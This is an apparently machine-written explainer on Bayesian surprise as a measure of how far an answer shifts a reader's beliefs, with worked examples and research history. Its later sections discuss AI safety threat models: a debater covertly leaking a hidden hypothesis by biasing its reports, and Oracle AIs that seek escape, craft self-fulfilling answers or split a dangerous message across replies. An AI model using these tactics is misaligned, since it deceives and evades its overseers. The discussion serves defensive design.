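# Bayesian surprise: measuring an answer's impact by how far it changes beliefs

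## How an answer changes a reader's beliefs, and how the change is measured

Bayesian surprise measures how far a piece of information changes the beliefs of the person who receives it. Neuroscientists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers compute it by comparing the probabilities the person holds before and after receiving the information. The score is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it rises the more they change.

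The measure is relevant to how much effect a single answer can have when an AI system only answers questions. Such a system makes no payments, runs no machinery and sends no messages to third parties, so it can affect the world only through its readers.

An analyst could measure an answer's impact by counting the bits in the message, by comparing the reader's beliefs before and after reading it, or by identifying what the reader does differently because of it. Counting bits is by far the easiest method and requires no knowledge of the reader, but people usually care most about actions in the end. Bayesian surprise measures the change in beliefs, which comes between the message and the action.

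### One answer about old floor tiles

A homeowner wants to remove the old tiles in her kitchen but doesn't know whether they contain asbestos. The two possible states of the world are that they do and that they don't. Based on the age of the house, she thinks there is a 50% chance that they do. The probabilities she assigns to the two states before reading the answer are her *prior*. She describes the tiles to an AI system, which answers that they probably contain asbestos.

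How much the answer should change her belief depends on how often the system would give it when a tile contains asbestos and when it doesn't. Suppose the system would say "probably asbestos" for 90% of such tiles that contain asbestos and 10% of those that don't. The *likelihood ratio* is the first figure divided by the second, which is nine, so the answer is nine times as likely if the tile contains asbestos. If the system said "probably asbestos" for every tile, the ratio would be one, and the answer would give her no reason to change her belief.

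Bayes' rule combines the prior with these likelihoods. For each state, multiply the prior probability by the probability of the answer in that state, then divide by the overall probability of the answer:

posterior(state) = prior(state) × P(answer if state) / P(answer)

For asbestos the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for no asbestos it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. They add up to 0.5, the probability the homeowner gave beforehand to receiving this answer. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives her *posterior*, the probabilities she holds after reading the answer: 90% for asbestos and 10% for no asbestos.

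The same calculation is shorter in odds. She starts at 1 to 1, multiplies by nine, and ends at 9 to 1, or 90%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so if the system gave this answer for 18% of tiles with asbestos and 2% of tiles without, she would still end at 90%.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, reduces the two sets of probabilities to a single number. For each state, divide the posterior by the prior and take the logarithm to base 2. Then average the logarithms, weighting each one by the posterior probability of its state:

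KL divergence = sum over states of posterior × log2(posterior / prior)

For the homeowner there are two terms:

- asbestos: 0.9 × log2(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.848 = 0.763
- no asbestos: 0.1 × log2(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.1 × (−2.322) = −0.232

They sum to 0.531. The Bayesian surprise of an answer is the KL divergence between the reader's posterior and prior for that particular answer, so this answer, for this reader, has a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats, and would give the same change as 0.37.)

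An answer that settled the matter, taking her from 50% to 100%, would score 1 × log2(1 / 0.5), or one bit. That is the most she could have learned, and the actual answer scored a little over half of it. The maximum depends on the prior. An answer that makes a reader certain of something she had thought 1% likely scores 6.64 bits.

In coding theory, the divergence is also the average number of extra bits needed per item when a code is designed for the old probabilities but the new ones are right. For example, someone might record whether each of many tiles contains asbestos, using the shortest possible code for the assumption that half of them do. If the true share is 90%, that code uses an average of 0.53 more bits per tile than necessary.

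Bayesian surprise doesn't measure whether the new beliefs are right. If the tiles turn out to be free of asbestos, the answer misled the homeowner, but it still scores 0.53 bits because the formula uses only her beliefs before and after the answer.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of methods for choosing which experiments to run, states that the divergence is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, which makes it usable as a measure of change. This holds even though individual terms can be negative, as one was above. The logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. If each ratio is inverted, to prior divided by posterior, its average under the posterior is the sum of the prior probabilities, which is one, and the logarithm of one is zero. The average of the logarithms is therefore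 at most zero, and the KL divergence, which is that average with its sign reversed, is at least zero. It equals zero only when the ratio is the same for every state, and that ratio must be one because both sets of probabilities add up to one. An answer therefore scores zero if it leaves all of the homeowner's probabilities unchanged, however long or well written it is, and scores above zero if it changes any of them.

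### Why the order matters

Swapping prior and posterior gives a different number. For the homeowner, the reversed sum is 0.5 × log2(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log2(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.424 + 1.161, or 0.74 bits. Each ratio is inverted, and the weights now come from the prior, so the state she has come to think unlikely gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

The 0.74 bits are the Bayesian surprise of a later answer that takes the reader back from 90% to 50%, for example because the system has now been given a photograph and withdraws its first answer. The first answer, which moved her from 50% to 90%, scored only 0.53 bits. Because the score depends on the direction of the change, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Nor can the scores of successive answers be added up to get the net effect of a conversation, since these two total 1.27 bits although she ends exactly where she began.

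Authors disagree about which direction of the divergence to call Bayesian surprise. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi) and *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, a more recent paper on curiosity, put the posterior first, as in the definition above. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) and *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) put the prior first. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which order each paper uses.

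Putting the posterior first keeps the divergence finite when an answer rules out a state that the reader had thought possible, as good answers often do. With the prior first, the divergence would be infinite in that case, because the formula divides by the state's posterior probability, which is now zero. With the posterior first, the divergence could be infinite only if a state's probability rose from exactly zero. Bayes' rule doesn't allow that, because it multiplies the prior, and a prior of zero stays zero.

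### Beliefs about what?

The score also depends on which states the analyst lists. Suppose the homeowner divides her 50% for asbestos into 40% for the white kind and 10% for the brown. "Probably asbestos" raises both by the same factor, to 72% and 18%, and the score stays at 0.53 bits because the answer does not help tell the two kinds apart. Suppose instead that the answer also points to the brown kind and leaves her at 18% for white and 72% for brown. That scores 1.61 bits, three times as much, although her overall probability of asbestos is still 90%. If she only wants to know whether to call a specialist contractor, the additional bit may be no use to her.

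An answer's impact can also be measured by how far it changes a reader's predictions of what she will observe, rather than her beliefs about the world. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe such a measure, called postdictive surprise, which compares predictions of the next observation before and after the observer updates her beliefs. Suppose the homeowner plans to send a tile to a laboratory whose test is right nine times in ten. She expects a positive result with probability 50% before the AI's answer and 82% after it. The divergence between those two forecasts, posterior first, is 0.32 bits. This is smaller than the 0.53 bits for her beliefs about the tiles because the test is sometimes wrong, so some of what she has learned does not affect what she expects the laboratory to report.

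### Surprisal and belief shift

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with Bayesian surprise. *Surprisal* is minus log2 of the probability the reader gave to receiving the answer. It measures how unexpected the answer was, regardless of how much it changed her beliefs. *Belief shift* is the difference between her posterior and prior probabilities, in percentage points. Most persuasion experiments report their results in this form. The homeowner gave this answer a probability of one half, so its surprisal is 1 bit. Her belief shift is 40 points.

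The three measures can rank the same events differently. The table compares four homeowners who receive the same answer from the same system and differ only in their priors. The system gives this answer for 90% of tiles with asbestos and 10% of tiles without.

| Prior | Posterior | Belief shift | Bayesian surprise | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 points | 0.15 bits | 3.21 bits |
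| 10% | 50% | 40 points | 0.74 bits | 2.47 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 points | 0.10 bits | 0.29 bits |

The homeowner who began at 1% should be the most surprised, since she thought this answer only about 11% likely, yet she remains fairly sure that her tiles are safe. Belief shift ranks her last, behind the homeowner who began at 90%. Bayesian surprise ranks her higher than that homeowner because it uses ratios, and her probability rose more than eightfold while the other's rose by a tenth. Ratios also separate the two middle rows, which have the same belief shift, because going from 10% to 50% is a fivefold rise and going from 50% to 90% is less than a twofold rise.

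*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus a remainder. The remainder is the surprisal the answer would have had for someone who already knew the state, averaged over the states using the posterior. For the original homeowner, the Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits and the remainder is 0.47 bits, which add up to a surprisal of 1 bit. The remainder is never negative when the possible answers can be listed and counted, so in that case Bayesian surprise cannot exceed surprisal. It can be much smaller, though. Suppose the AI system picks at random among 1,024 equally good wordings of its answer. The exact text the homeowner sees is then 1,024 times less probable, so its surprisal rises from 1 bit to 11. The likelihood ratio is still nine, so she still ends at 90% and the Bayesian surprise is still 0.53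 bits.

An experiment in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* used a design that separates the two. On each trial, subjects received a shape and a tone together, each either "good" or "bad", and then won or lost a few pence. At any given time only the shapes or only the tones predicted the outcome, with 90% reliability, and the subjects had to work out which. The rule switched five or six times in a session of 60 trials.

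Suppose a subject is 90% sure that shapes, rather than tones, determine whether she wins or loses money. She gets a good shape with a bad tone, and loses. The probability of a loss was 10% if shapes count and 90% if tones count, so overall she thought it 18% likely. By Bayes' rule, her belief that shapes count drops from 90% to 50%. The surprisal is 2.47 bits and the Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits. On another trial, the shape and tone are both good, and she loses again. This loss had a probability of 10% under either rule, so its surprisal is higher, at 3.32 bits. But because the likelihood ratio is one, her belief about the rule doesn't change, and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

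Surprisal alone therefore does not determine an answer's Bayesian surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues, who compare 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, derive this formally and add that calculating Bayesian surprise requires the observer's full set of beliefs. Calculating surprisal requires only the probability that the reader gave to the answer.

### Where the measure came from

In *On information and sufficiency*, Kullback and Leibler (1951) presented their divergence as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information for communication. According to *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, they were addressing the statistical problem of discriminating between populations.

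Five years later Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's ideas to what an experimenter learns, starting from a prior. His measure, now known as *expected information gain*, is Bayesian surprise averaged over the results that the experimenter thought possible. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that he began instead with the fall in entropy, the experimenter's overall uncertainty, between prior and posterior. The two measures agree on average but can differ widely for a single result. If an answer takes a homeowner from 90% to 10%, she is exactly as uncertain as before, so her entropy has not fallen, but the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. Scientists still commonly use the divergence under the name information gain, for instance in *A decade of airborne electromagnetic surveying Lake Menindee (Australia)* (2026), a geophysical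 study.

The word "surprise" came later, from research on perception and attention. Modirshanechi and colleagues trace the definition to a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Pierre Baldi. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, note that Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues had proposed the same quantity earlier, as a "curiosity reward" for learning machines. A 2005 paper by Itti and Baldi made the name familiar. They used the measure to predict where people look while watching video, and gave it a unit, the "wow". One wow is a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis, and the total for an observation is the average over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. For the homeowner, asbestos became 1.8 times as probable (0.85 wows), and its absence became one-fifth as probable (minus 2.32 wows). Weighted at 0.9 and 0.1, these make 0.53 wows. With base-2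 logarithms, one wow equals one bit.

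## The case for measuring the change in belief

People ask questions to find things out, so one way to judge an answer is by how much the person learns from it. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, put this in Bayesian terms. Data turn an observer's prior into a posterior, and the distance between the two is the amount of information the observer has received. On this view, the same text can carry a lot of information for one reader and none for another. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, gives the example of the DNA sequence of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters that matters greatly to medical researchers and means nothing to a layman.

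As early as 1956, Lindley applied his measure, expected information gain, to experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. He contrasted this with the work of the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how useful they are for making decisions.

Expected information gain depends on the prior, but sometimes one experiment has a higher expected gain than another whatever the prior. Suppose the homeowner can ask either of two AI systems about her tiles, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time. If her prior for asbestos is 50%, she can expect 0.53 bits from the more accurate system and 0.28 from the other. If her prior is 90%, she can expect 0.21 and 0.10. The more accurate system has the higher expected gain for every prior except 0% and 100%, because anyone with its answers could imitate the other system by reversing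 one answer in eight at random. Blackwell's method also ranks the more accurate system higher.

Statisticians now call the quantity Lindley's measure. They use it widely to develop priors, choose models and design experiments, according to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. But Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that there is still no universal agreement on what can count as a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

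### The argument from consistency

Itti and Baldi claim that theirs is the only consistent definition of surprise. Their first premise is that surprise requires uncertainty, since an observer who could predict everything would never be surprised. Their second is that surprise is relative to the observer, because the same data can surprise one person and not another, or the same person today and not tomorrow. They then appeal to a result from probability and decision theory that the only consistent way to reason under uncertainty is to hold probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. They conclude that a definition of surprise must use probabilities and compare the observer's prior with her posterior.

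This is a good argument for measuring the change in belief, but it doesn't establish which formula to use. Many formulas compare two sets of probabilities, and Itti and Baldi choose the KL divergence for its "well-known theoretical advantages". In 2002 Baldi had used much the same argument to support the KL divergence with the prior first, which gives different numbers.

According to both papers, an advantage of the divergence is that it doesn't depend on the units or scale the analyst uses to describe the possible states. This matters for continuous quantities. Suppose an answer gives a length, and the reader's expectations form a smooth curve over possible lengths. Her probability per centimetre is a hundredth of her probability per metre, so surprisal computed from these figures is 6.64 bits higher in centimetres, although the answer is the same. *Contrast Information Dynamics*, a paper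 on how people process sequences such as music, rejects surprisal for continuous data for this reason. In the KL divergence, the change of units affects the prior and posterior equally and cancels out.

### Television snow

The best-known argument for Bayesian surprise uses the example of "snow", the flickering random dots on an analogue television with no signal. Baldi points out that snow carries more information in Shannon's sense than any programme, although it is the most boring thing a television can show.

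Suppose a screen of 10,000 dots shows snow, with each dot equally likely to be black or white. Any particular pattern has a probability of one in 2 to the power of 10,000, so its surprisal is 10,000 bits. A viewer watching the news thinks there is a 1% chance that the signal is about to fail. When the first frame of snow appears, her probability that the signal has failed rises from 1% to almost 100%, because a news broadcast would practically never produce such a picture. This is a Bayesian surprise of 6.64 bits. The next frame is a new random pattern, and its surprisal is again 10,000 bits. But she already believes that the signal has failed, so her beliefs barely change and the Bayesian surprise is practically zero.

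Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who has to transmit every frame exactly needs all 10,000 bits each time, but the viewer learns something only when the snow begins. Baldi remarks that it might be a sign of a storm, an earthquake, a curious toddler or a military coup.

The argument depends on what the viewer's beliefs are about. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, note that someone who doesn't understand English may put CNN and the BBC in a single category of channels she can't follow, so switching between them hardly changes her beliefs. At the other extreme, a viewer could have a separate hypothesis for every possible arrangement of dots. Each frame would then eliminate all the arrangements but one, and its Bayesian surprise would be the full 10,000 bits.

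Zarcone and colleagues report that the surprisal of a word equals the KL divergence between a listener's probabilities for possible utterances before and after she hears it. The word rules out every utterance that doesn't fit and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/p, where p is the word's probability. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of 1/p. Bayesian surprise therefore equals surprisal when the states are the possible texts themselves. The two can differ when the states are facts about the world, such as whether a tile contains asbestos, and those facts are usually what the reader of an answer wants to know.

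A single improbable event can be just as uninformative if it is equally improbable under both of the observer's hypotheses, like the loss after a good shape and a good tone. A method that looks for outliers would flag such an event as important, which Itti and Baldi call a false positive.

Baldi doesn't claim that Bayesian surprise also measures relevance. Someone searching the web for a car may be very surprised to find a picture of Marilyn Monroe, even though it has little relevance to the search. He suggests that relevance might be the divergence between a person's probabilities over possible *actions* before and after she sees the data, but leaves open how to list the actions.

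### Single answers and their average

Lindley's measure, the average Bayesian surprise of the possible answers, equals the *mutual information* between answer and state. Mutual information measures how strongly two uncertain things are related and is zero if they are independent.

The average is:

sum over answers of P(answer) × [sum over states of P(state | answer) × log2(P(state | answer) / P(state))]

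The product of P(answer) and P(state | answer) is the probability that the answer and the state occur together. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(answer) puts the same joint probability inside the logarithm:

sum over answers and states of P(answer and state) × log2(P(answer and state) / (P(answer) × P(state)))

This is the definition of mutual information. *Information Guided Exploration of Scalar Values and Isocontours in Ensemble Datasets* gives this derivation and a parallel one for another way to score a single answer, the fall in the reader's entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal of the states. It is 1 bit for a reader at 50% and 0.47 bits for a reader at 90%, who has less left to find out. The fall in entropy also averages to the mutual information.

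The table gives both scores for a homeowner who is 90% sure her tiles contain asbestos and asks the system that is right nine times in ten.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Posterior for asbestos | Bayesian surprise | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably asbestos" | 82% | 98.8% | 0.10 bits | 0.37 bits |
| "Probably not asbestos" | 18% | 50% | 0.74 bits | −0.53 bits |
| Average | | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

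The answer "probably not asbestos" lowers her probability of asbestos from 90% to 50%. She is now less certain than before she asked, so the entropy of her beliefs has risen by 0.53 bits, and a measure based on entropy would count the answer as a loss of information. But this answer changes her beliefs more than the other answer would have, so it has the higher Bayesian surprise.

The average equals the mutual information only when the posterior comes first in the divergence. With the prior first, the average in this example would be 0.25 bits. Baldi, who put the prior first in 2002, shows that his version averages to the divergence that defines mutual information, but with its two distributions swapped.

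The neuroscientists Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister (1999) asked which of these scores is the right one for a single message. Their messages were the responses of nerve cells, and the states were the stimuli that might have caused them. In this field the fall in entropy is called *specific information* and Bayesian surprise is called *specific surprise*. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) summarises what they proved about measures of a single message that average to the mutual information. Specific information is the only additive one and specific surprise is the only one that is never negative, so no such measure has both properties.

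Additivity means that the scores of successive messages add up to the score of all of them together. Suppose a homeowner starts at 50% and two independent systems, each right nine times in ten, both tell her that the tiles probably contain asbestos. She moves to 90% and then to 98.8%. Her entropy falls by 0.53 bits and then by 0.37, for a total of 0.90 bits, the same as if she had read both answers at once. The Bayesian surprise of the two answers is 0.53 and 0.10 bits, a total of 0.63, but reading them together would give 0.90 bits. Total Bayesian surprise therefore depends on how the analyst divides the text into answers. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* describes this as the main drawback of specific surprise and says it causes many difficulties with sequences of observations, though neuroscientists have used the measure widely.

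A score that can be negative is the more serious problem when measuring the effect of one answer, and Baldi rejects the difference in entropy for this reason. An answer that overturns a confident belief has a large effect on the reader, so it makes little sense to score it below an answer she ignores. The answer that overturns her belief may also be the more valuable one. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of how nerve cells encode stimuli, describes the same effect. When an unusual stimulus appears, weak evidence for it at first raises the entropy of the posterior, even though the posterior has become more correct. Similarly, if the homeowner's tiles are free of asbestos, the answer that took her from 90% to 50% left her less certain but closer to the truth.

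According to *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory*, DeWeese and Meister interpret specific surprise as emphasising observations that move an estimate towards values that had seemed very unlikely. The economists Frankel and Kamenica later based the choice of measure on decisions, asking when a measure equals the value of news to someone who has to act.

### Does surprise predict where people look?

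Itti and Baldi tested their theory by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched video clips. The 50 clips ran to more than 25 minutes in total and included crowded outdoor scenes, video games, news, sports and commercials. Four of the eight people saw each clip. The eye tracker recorded 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

A computer program calculated the surprise at every location on the screen. It passed each small patch of the image through 72 detectors for simple features such as colour, orientation and motion, and kept a probability distribution over models of each patch. It measured surprise by how much each new frame changed that distribution. Itti and Baldi then compared the surprise at the points where people looked with the surprise at random points.

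They found that 72% of gaze shifts went to locations that were more surprising than average. The figure rose to 76% when at least two observers chose the same target, 80% for at least three and 84% for all four. Surprise also predicted gaze better than the five other measures they tried. It scored nearly 20% higher than the next best, which measures how much of an outlier each location is, and 60% higher than the best measure based on still images.

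The program's output also illustrates the snow argument. A blinking light on a still background remains an outlier as long as it blinks, but it is surprising only for a moment. Randomly coloured pixels keep every detector active but soon stop being surprising.

The experiment is weaker evidence about beliefs than these figures suggest, because the beliefs it measured were the program's. The program calculated surprise from low-level image features, and Itti and Baldi state that it did not account for the observers' high-level beliefs. A viewer who sees a politician she thought was dead may revise many beliefs even though the colours and edges on the screen hardly change. Surprise was also a less accurate predictor of where one observer would look than a map made from the gaze of the other three. In Baldi and Itti's later experiment, surprise scored 0.7 on a scale where chance is 0.5, compared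 with 0.6 for simple contrast and 0.8 for the agreement between human observers.

Very surprising events can attract less attention than moderately surprising ones. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* that rhesus monkeys attend most to moderately surprising events. Zarcone and colleagues describe a similar result for human infants, with surprisal as the measure. A very surprising input may be too hard to process.

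*Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* came closer to measuring people's own beliefs. On each trial, subjects marked on a rating bar how strongly they believed that shapes or tones currently predicted the outcome. They could do this because the task had only two hypotheses and the experimenters had explained both in advance.

### The confident observer

The main objection to Bayesian surprise is that a confident observer barely changes her beliefs, even when she sees something important. Baldi showed that when an observer learns from data one item at a time, the surprise of each new item is roughly inversely proportional to the number of items she has already seen.

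Suppose a surveyor wants to know what share of the old kitchens in her town contain asbestos, and at first treats every share as equally likely. Her first laboratory result has a Bayesian surprise of 0.28 bits. If the results before it are evenly split between positive and negative, the nineteenth has a Bayesian surprise of 0.035 bits, and the 199th, under the same condition, 0.0036 bits. All three results have a surprisal of 1 bit, because before each one she thinks a positive and a negative equally likely.

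This is right for the surveyor, since she learns very little from the 199th result. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that the same arithmetic makes observers "stubborn". They cite the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. Physicists had so much earlier data on particle lifetimes that one exception would hardly have changed their beliefs, and Bayesian surprise could have led them to dismiss it as an anomaly.

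The strength of this objection depends on which beliefs the analyst counts. One long-lived particle barely changes an estimate of how long such particles usually live. It could greatly change the probability that a new kind of particle exists, if the physicist was already considering that hypothesis. If she wasn't, the problem is harder, because Bayes' rule can only move probability between hypotheses she already has. Baldi concedes that when data no longer surprise an observer, her hypotheses may be good or the whole set may need replacing, and she can't tell which from the measure.

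Several rival measures try to correct for confidence. *Balancing New Against Old Information* proposed *Confidence-Corrected surprise*, which compares the observer's current beliefs with those of a beginner who started from a flat prior, with every state equally likely, and saw only the new data. Suppose the system that is right nine times in ten tells a homeowner that her tiles probably contain asbestos. A beginner would then put the probability of asbestos at 90%. If the homeowner's own prior was also 90%, the corrected surprise is zero. If her prior was 1%, it is 3.2 bits. Her ordinary Bayesian surprise would be 0.10 bits with the 90% prior and 0.15 bits with the 1% prior, so it hardly distinguishes an answer that confirms a confident belief from one that contradicts it.

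In the same paper, Modirshanechi and colleagues show where the larger number comes from. The corrected score starts with a "raw" surprise, the sum of the answer's surprisal and its Bayesian surprise (with the prior first), and then adjusts it for how confident the observer was. Because the score includes surprisal, it responds to an unexpected answer even if the observer is too sure of herself to change her mind.

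*Bayes Factor surprise* divides the probability a beginner would give the new data by the probability the observer gave it. The homeowner who put the chance of asbestos at 1% gave the answer "probably asbestos" a probability of 10.8%, and a beginner would give it 50%, so the ratio is 4.6. For the homeowner who put the chance at 90%, the ratio is 0.6. Wang and colleagues object that both corrections depend on choosing a suitable prior for the beginner, which is often difficult and subjective.

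These measures are useful for deciding when an observer should look again, but they are less suited to measuring an answer's impact. The answer's only effect on the homeowner's beliefs about the tiles was to move her from 1% to 8.3%. The 3.2 bits measure how far her old beliefs were from those of a hypothetical beginner.

*Residual Information surprise* instead subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome from the surprisal of the outcome that occurred. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, every throw scores zero. Every frame of television snow also scores zero once the viewer knows the signal has gone. Wang and colleagues point out that calculating this measure requires the true probability of the most likely outcome, which an observer usually doesn't know.

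Wang and colleagues propose *Mutual Information Surprise*, which scores a series of observations instead of a single one. A system records pairs of inputs and outputs, such as places and the pollution measured there, and estimates the mutual information between them. The score is the change in this estimate after a batch of new observations. Wang and colleagues derive a range in which the score should stay if the underlying relationship is stable. A score above the range suggests that the system has found something new or that noise has fallen, while a lower one suggests that the system is collecting redundant data or that the process has become noisier.

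Six simulations tested the measure using a function that returns the remainder when a number is divided by ten. The score fell below the range when the system sampled the same point a hundred times and when random digits replaced the function's outputs. It rose above the range when new inputs began to produce outputs the system had never seen. During ordinary exploration, it stayed inside the range, while surprisal and Bayesian surprise varied erratically. The comparison used postdictive surprise, which measures changes in predictions, as its version of Bayesian surprise.

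In a simulation of changing air pollution, adding a set of rules based on the new measure to four existing methods for choosing where to sample reduced the average estimation error by 24% to 76%. The rules also control when the system explores more widely and when it discards old data, so the improvement can't be credited to the measure alone.

Mutual Information Surprise cannot replace Bayesian surprise for measuring a single answer. It measures how well a growing body of data reveals a relationship, without reference to any reader's beliefs. It also needs at least two new observations because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a single observation might be informative or simply wrong, and it is impossible to tell which without more data.

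## The case for counting the bits in the answer

Counting the bits in an answer requires no knowledge of the reader, so the operator of an AI system can cap the number in advance, for example by letting the system send only "yes" or "no". The same cap applies to every reader, and it is useful because an answer's length limits how far, on average, the answer can change beliefs.

"Bit" has two meanings in this argument. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, distinguishes a binary digit, which is a 0 or 1 in a message, from a bit, which is an amount of information. He compares a binary digit to a pint bottle, which can hold anything from nothing to a pint of milk. Averaged over its two values, a binary digit conveys between zero and one bit. An answer's length in binary digits is therefore only an upper limit on the information it can convey on average.

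### From length to belief change

The homeowner is 90% sure that her tiles contain asbestos, and she asks the system that is right nine times in ten. It replies with one binary digit, 1 for "probably asbestos" and 0 for "probably not".

1. Her expected Bayesian surprise equals the mutual information between the answer and the state, which the previous section derived. For her it is 0.21 bits.

2. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, which is the reader's uncertainty about what the system will reply. Mutual information is that entropy minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the state. The homeowner expects a 1 with probability 82%, so the entropy of the answer is 0.68 bits. Someone who knew what the tiles contained would still not know whether the system was about to make a mistake, which leaves 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.21 bits. Since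 the amount subtracted is never negative, the result is never more than the entropy of the answer.

3. The entropy of the answer cannot exceed its length. A string of L binary digits has 2^L possible values, and its entropy is highest when they are all equally likely, at L bits. Here L is 1.

Put together:

expected Bayesian surprise = mutual information ≤ entropy of the answer ≤ length in bits

For this homeowner, the figures are 0.21, 0.21, 0.68 and 1. For a homeowner who starts at 50%, they are 0.53, 0.53, 1 and 1. Only the last figure is the same for every reader and every question, so an operator who allows ten binary digits knows that no reader can expect more than ten bits of Bayesian surprise.

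The operator has to count every reply the reader could receive. If the system can stay silent as well as answer "yes" or "no", there are three possible replies, and the cap rises from 1 bit to 1.58. If messages can have any length from one to ten binary digits, rather than exactly ten, there are 2,046 possible messages, and the cap rises from 10 bits to almost 11. The delay before a reply can also carry information if the reader can time it.

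Expected Bayesian surprise also cannot exceed the reader's initial uncertainty about the state. A homeowner considering only two possibilities can expect to learn at most one bit about which is true, even from a whole book.

### A bound on what a debate reveals

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, apply the same reasoning to AI debate. In the version they examine, one AI system defends a claim and another cross-examines it before a verifier with much less computing power. The hope is that the verifier can reach the right verdict on questions too hard for it to settle alone. Holland and colleagues ask what else the verifier might come to believe from the debate. Suppose the claim is that a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove this honestly while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the verifier was never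 asked to judge.

They call that second question the hidden hypothesis and measure the leak by the mutual information between it and everything the verifier sees. In each round of their model, the debater reports a probability, which is used to draw one binary digit of the transcript at random. The debater can make the digits depend on the hidden hypothesis by slightly raising or lowering the probabilities it reports.

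An appendix to the paper states the bound. In each round, the expected KL divergence between the verifier's new and old beliefs about the hidden hypothesis equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the new digit, so any limit on the information the digit can carry also limits the expected change in belief. These expected changes add up across rounds to a total no greater than the verifier's initial uncertainty, although the Bayesian surprise of individual answers does not add up this way. If the verifier initially thinks neglect is 20% likely, the total expected change is at most 0.72 bits, however long the debate lasts.

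The paper's main result is that the amount a debater can leak grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty, while reports with a small enough bias hardly affect the verdict. A cap on each round is therefore weak protection if the number of rounds is unlimited. Holland and colleagues mention shorter interactions as a possible remedy, but warn that the effect on correctness would need separate analysis.

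### Restricting an AI to a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a cap of this kind for Oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping human control, and could send at least one message that would eventually lead to its release. If the Oracle could write anything, it would send that message.

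Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* can only choose from a list of permitted answers. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with "yes" or "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

Letting an Oracle word its own answers is risky even if it cannot escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an Oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true. If it has a lot of freedom in how to phrase a prediction, it may find a phrasing that makes the prediction fulfil itself. Having it choose from a short list removes most of that freedom, but not all. Suppose the Oracle picks from a list of companies and its reward depends on how well the chosen company's shares perform over the next week. If investors trust the Oracle and buy those shares, they help make its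 answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, accepts that answers chosen from a list can be self-confirming but argues that a short list leaves less room for manipulation.

Short answers can also combine into a long one. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five binary digits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten digits. They could ask one Oracle for the first five digits and another for the rest. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe, and the two Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if people can check the first half and reward the first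 Oracle before they question the second. For the same reason, an Oracle's reward should depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several replies that look harmless.

### A one-bit answer with 20 bits of surprise

The bound applies to the average over possible answers, and a single answer can far exceed it. Lecture slides from the University of Liège compare two guessing games. In the first, a player identifies a number from 0 to 63 by asking six yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities, so every reply gives her one bit. In the second, a submarine is hidden in one of 64 squares, and she names a square and hears "found" or "miss". "Miss" has a probability of 63 in 64 and gives her 0.02 bits, while "found" gives her six bits, even though there are only two possible replies.

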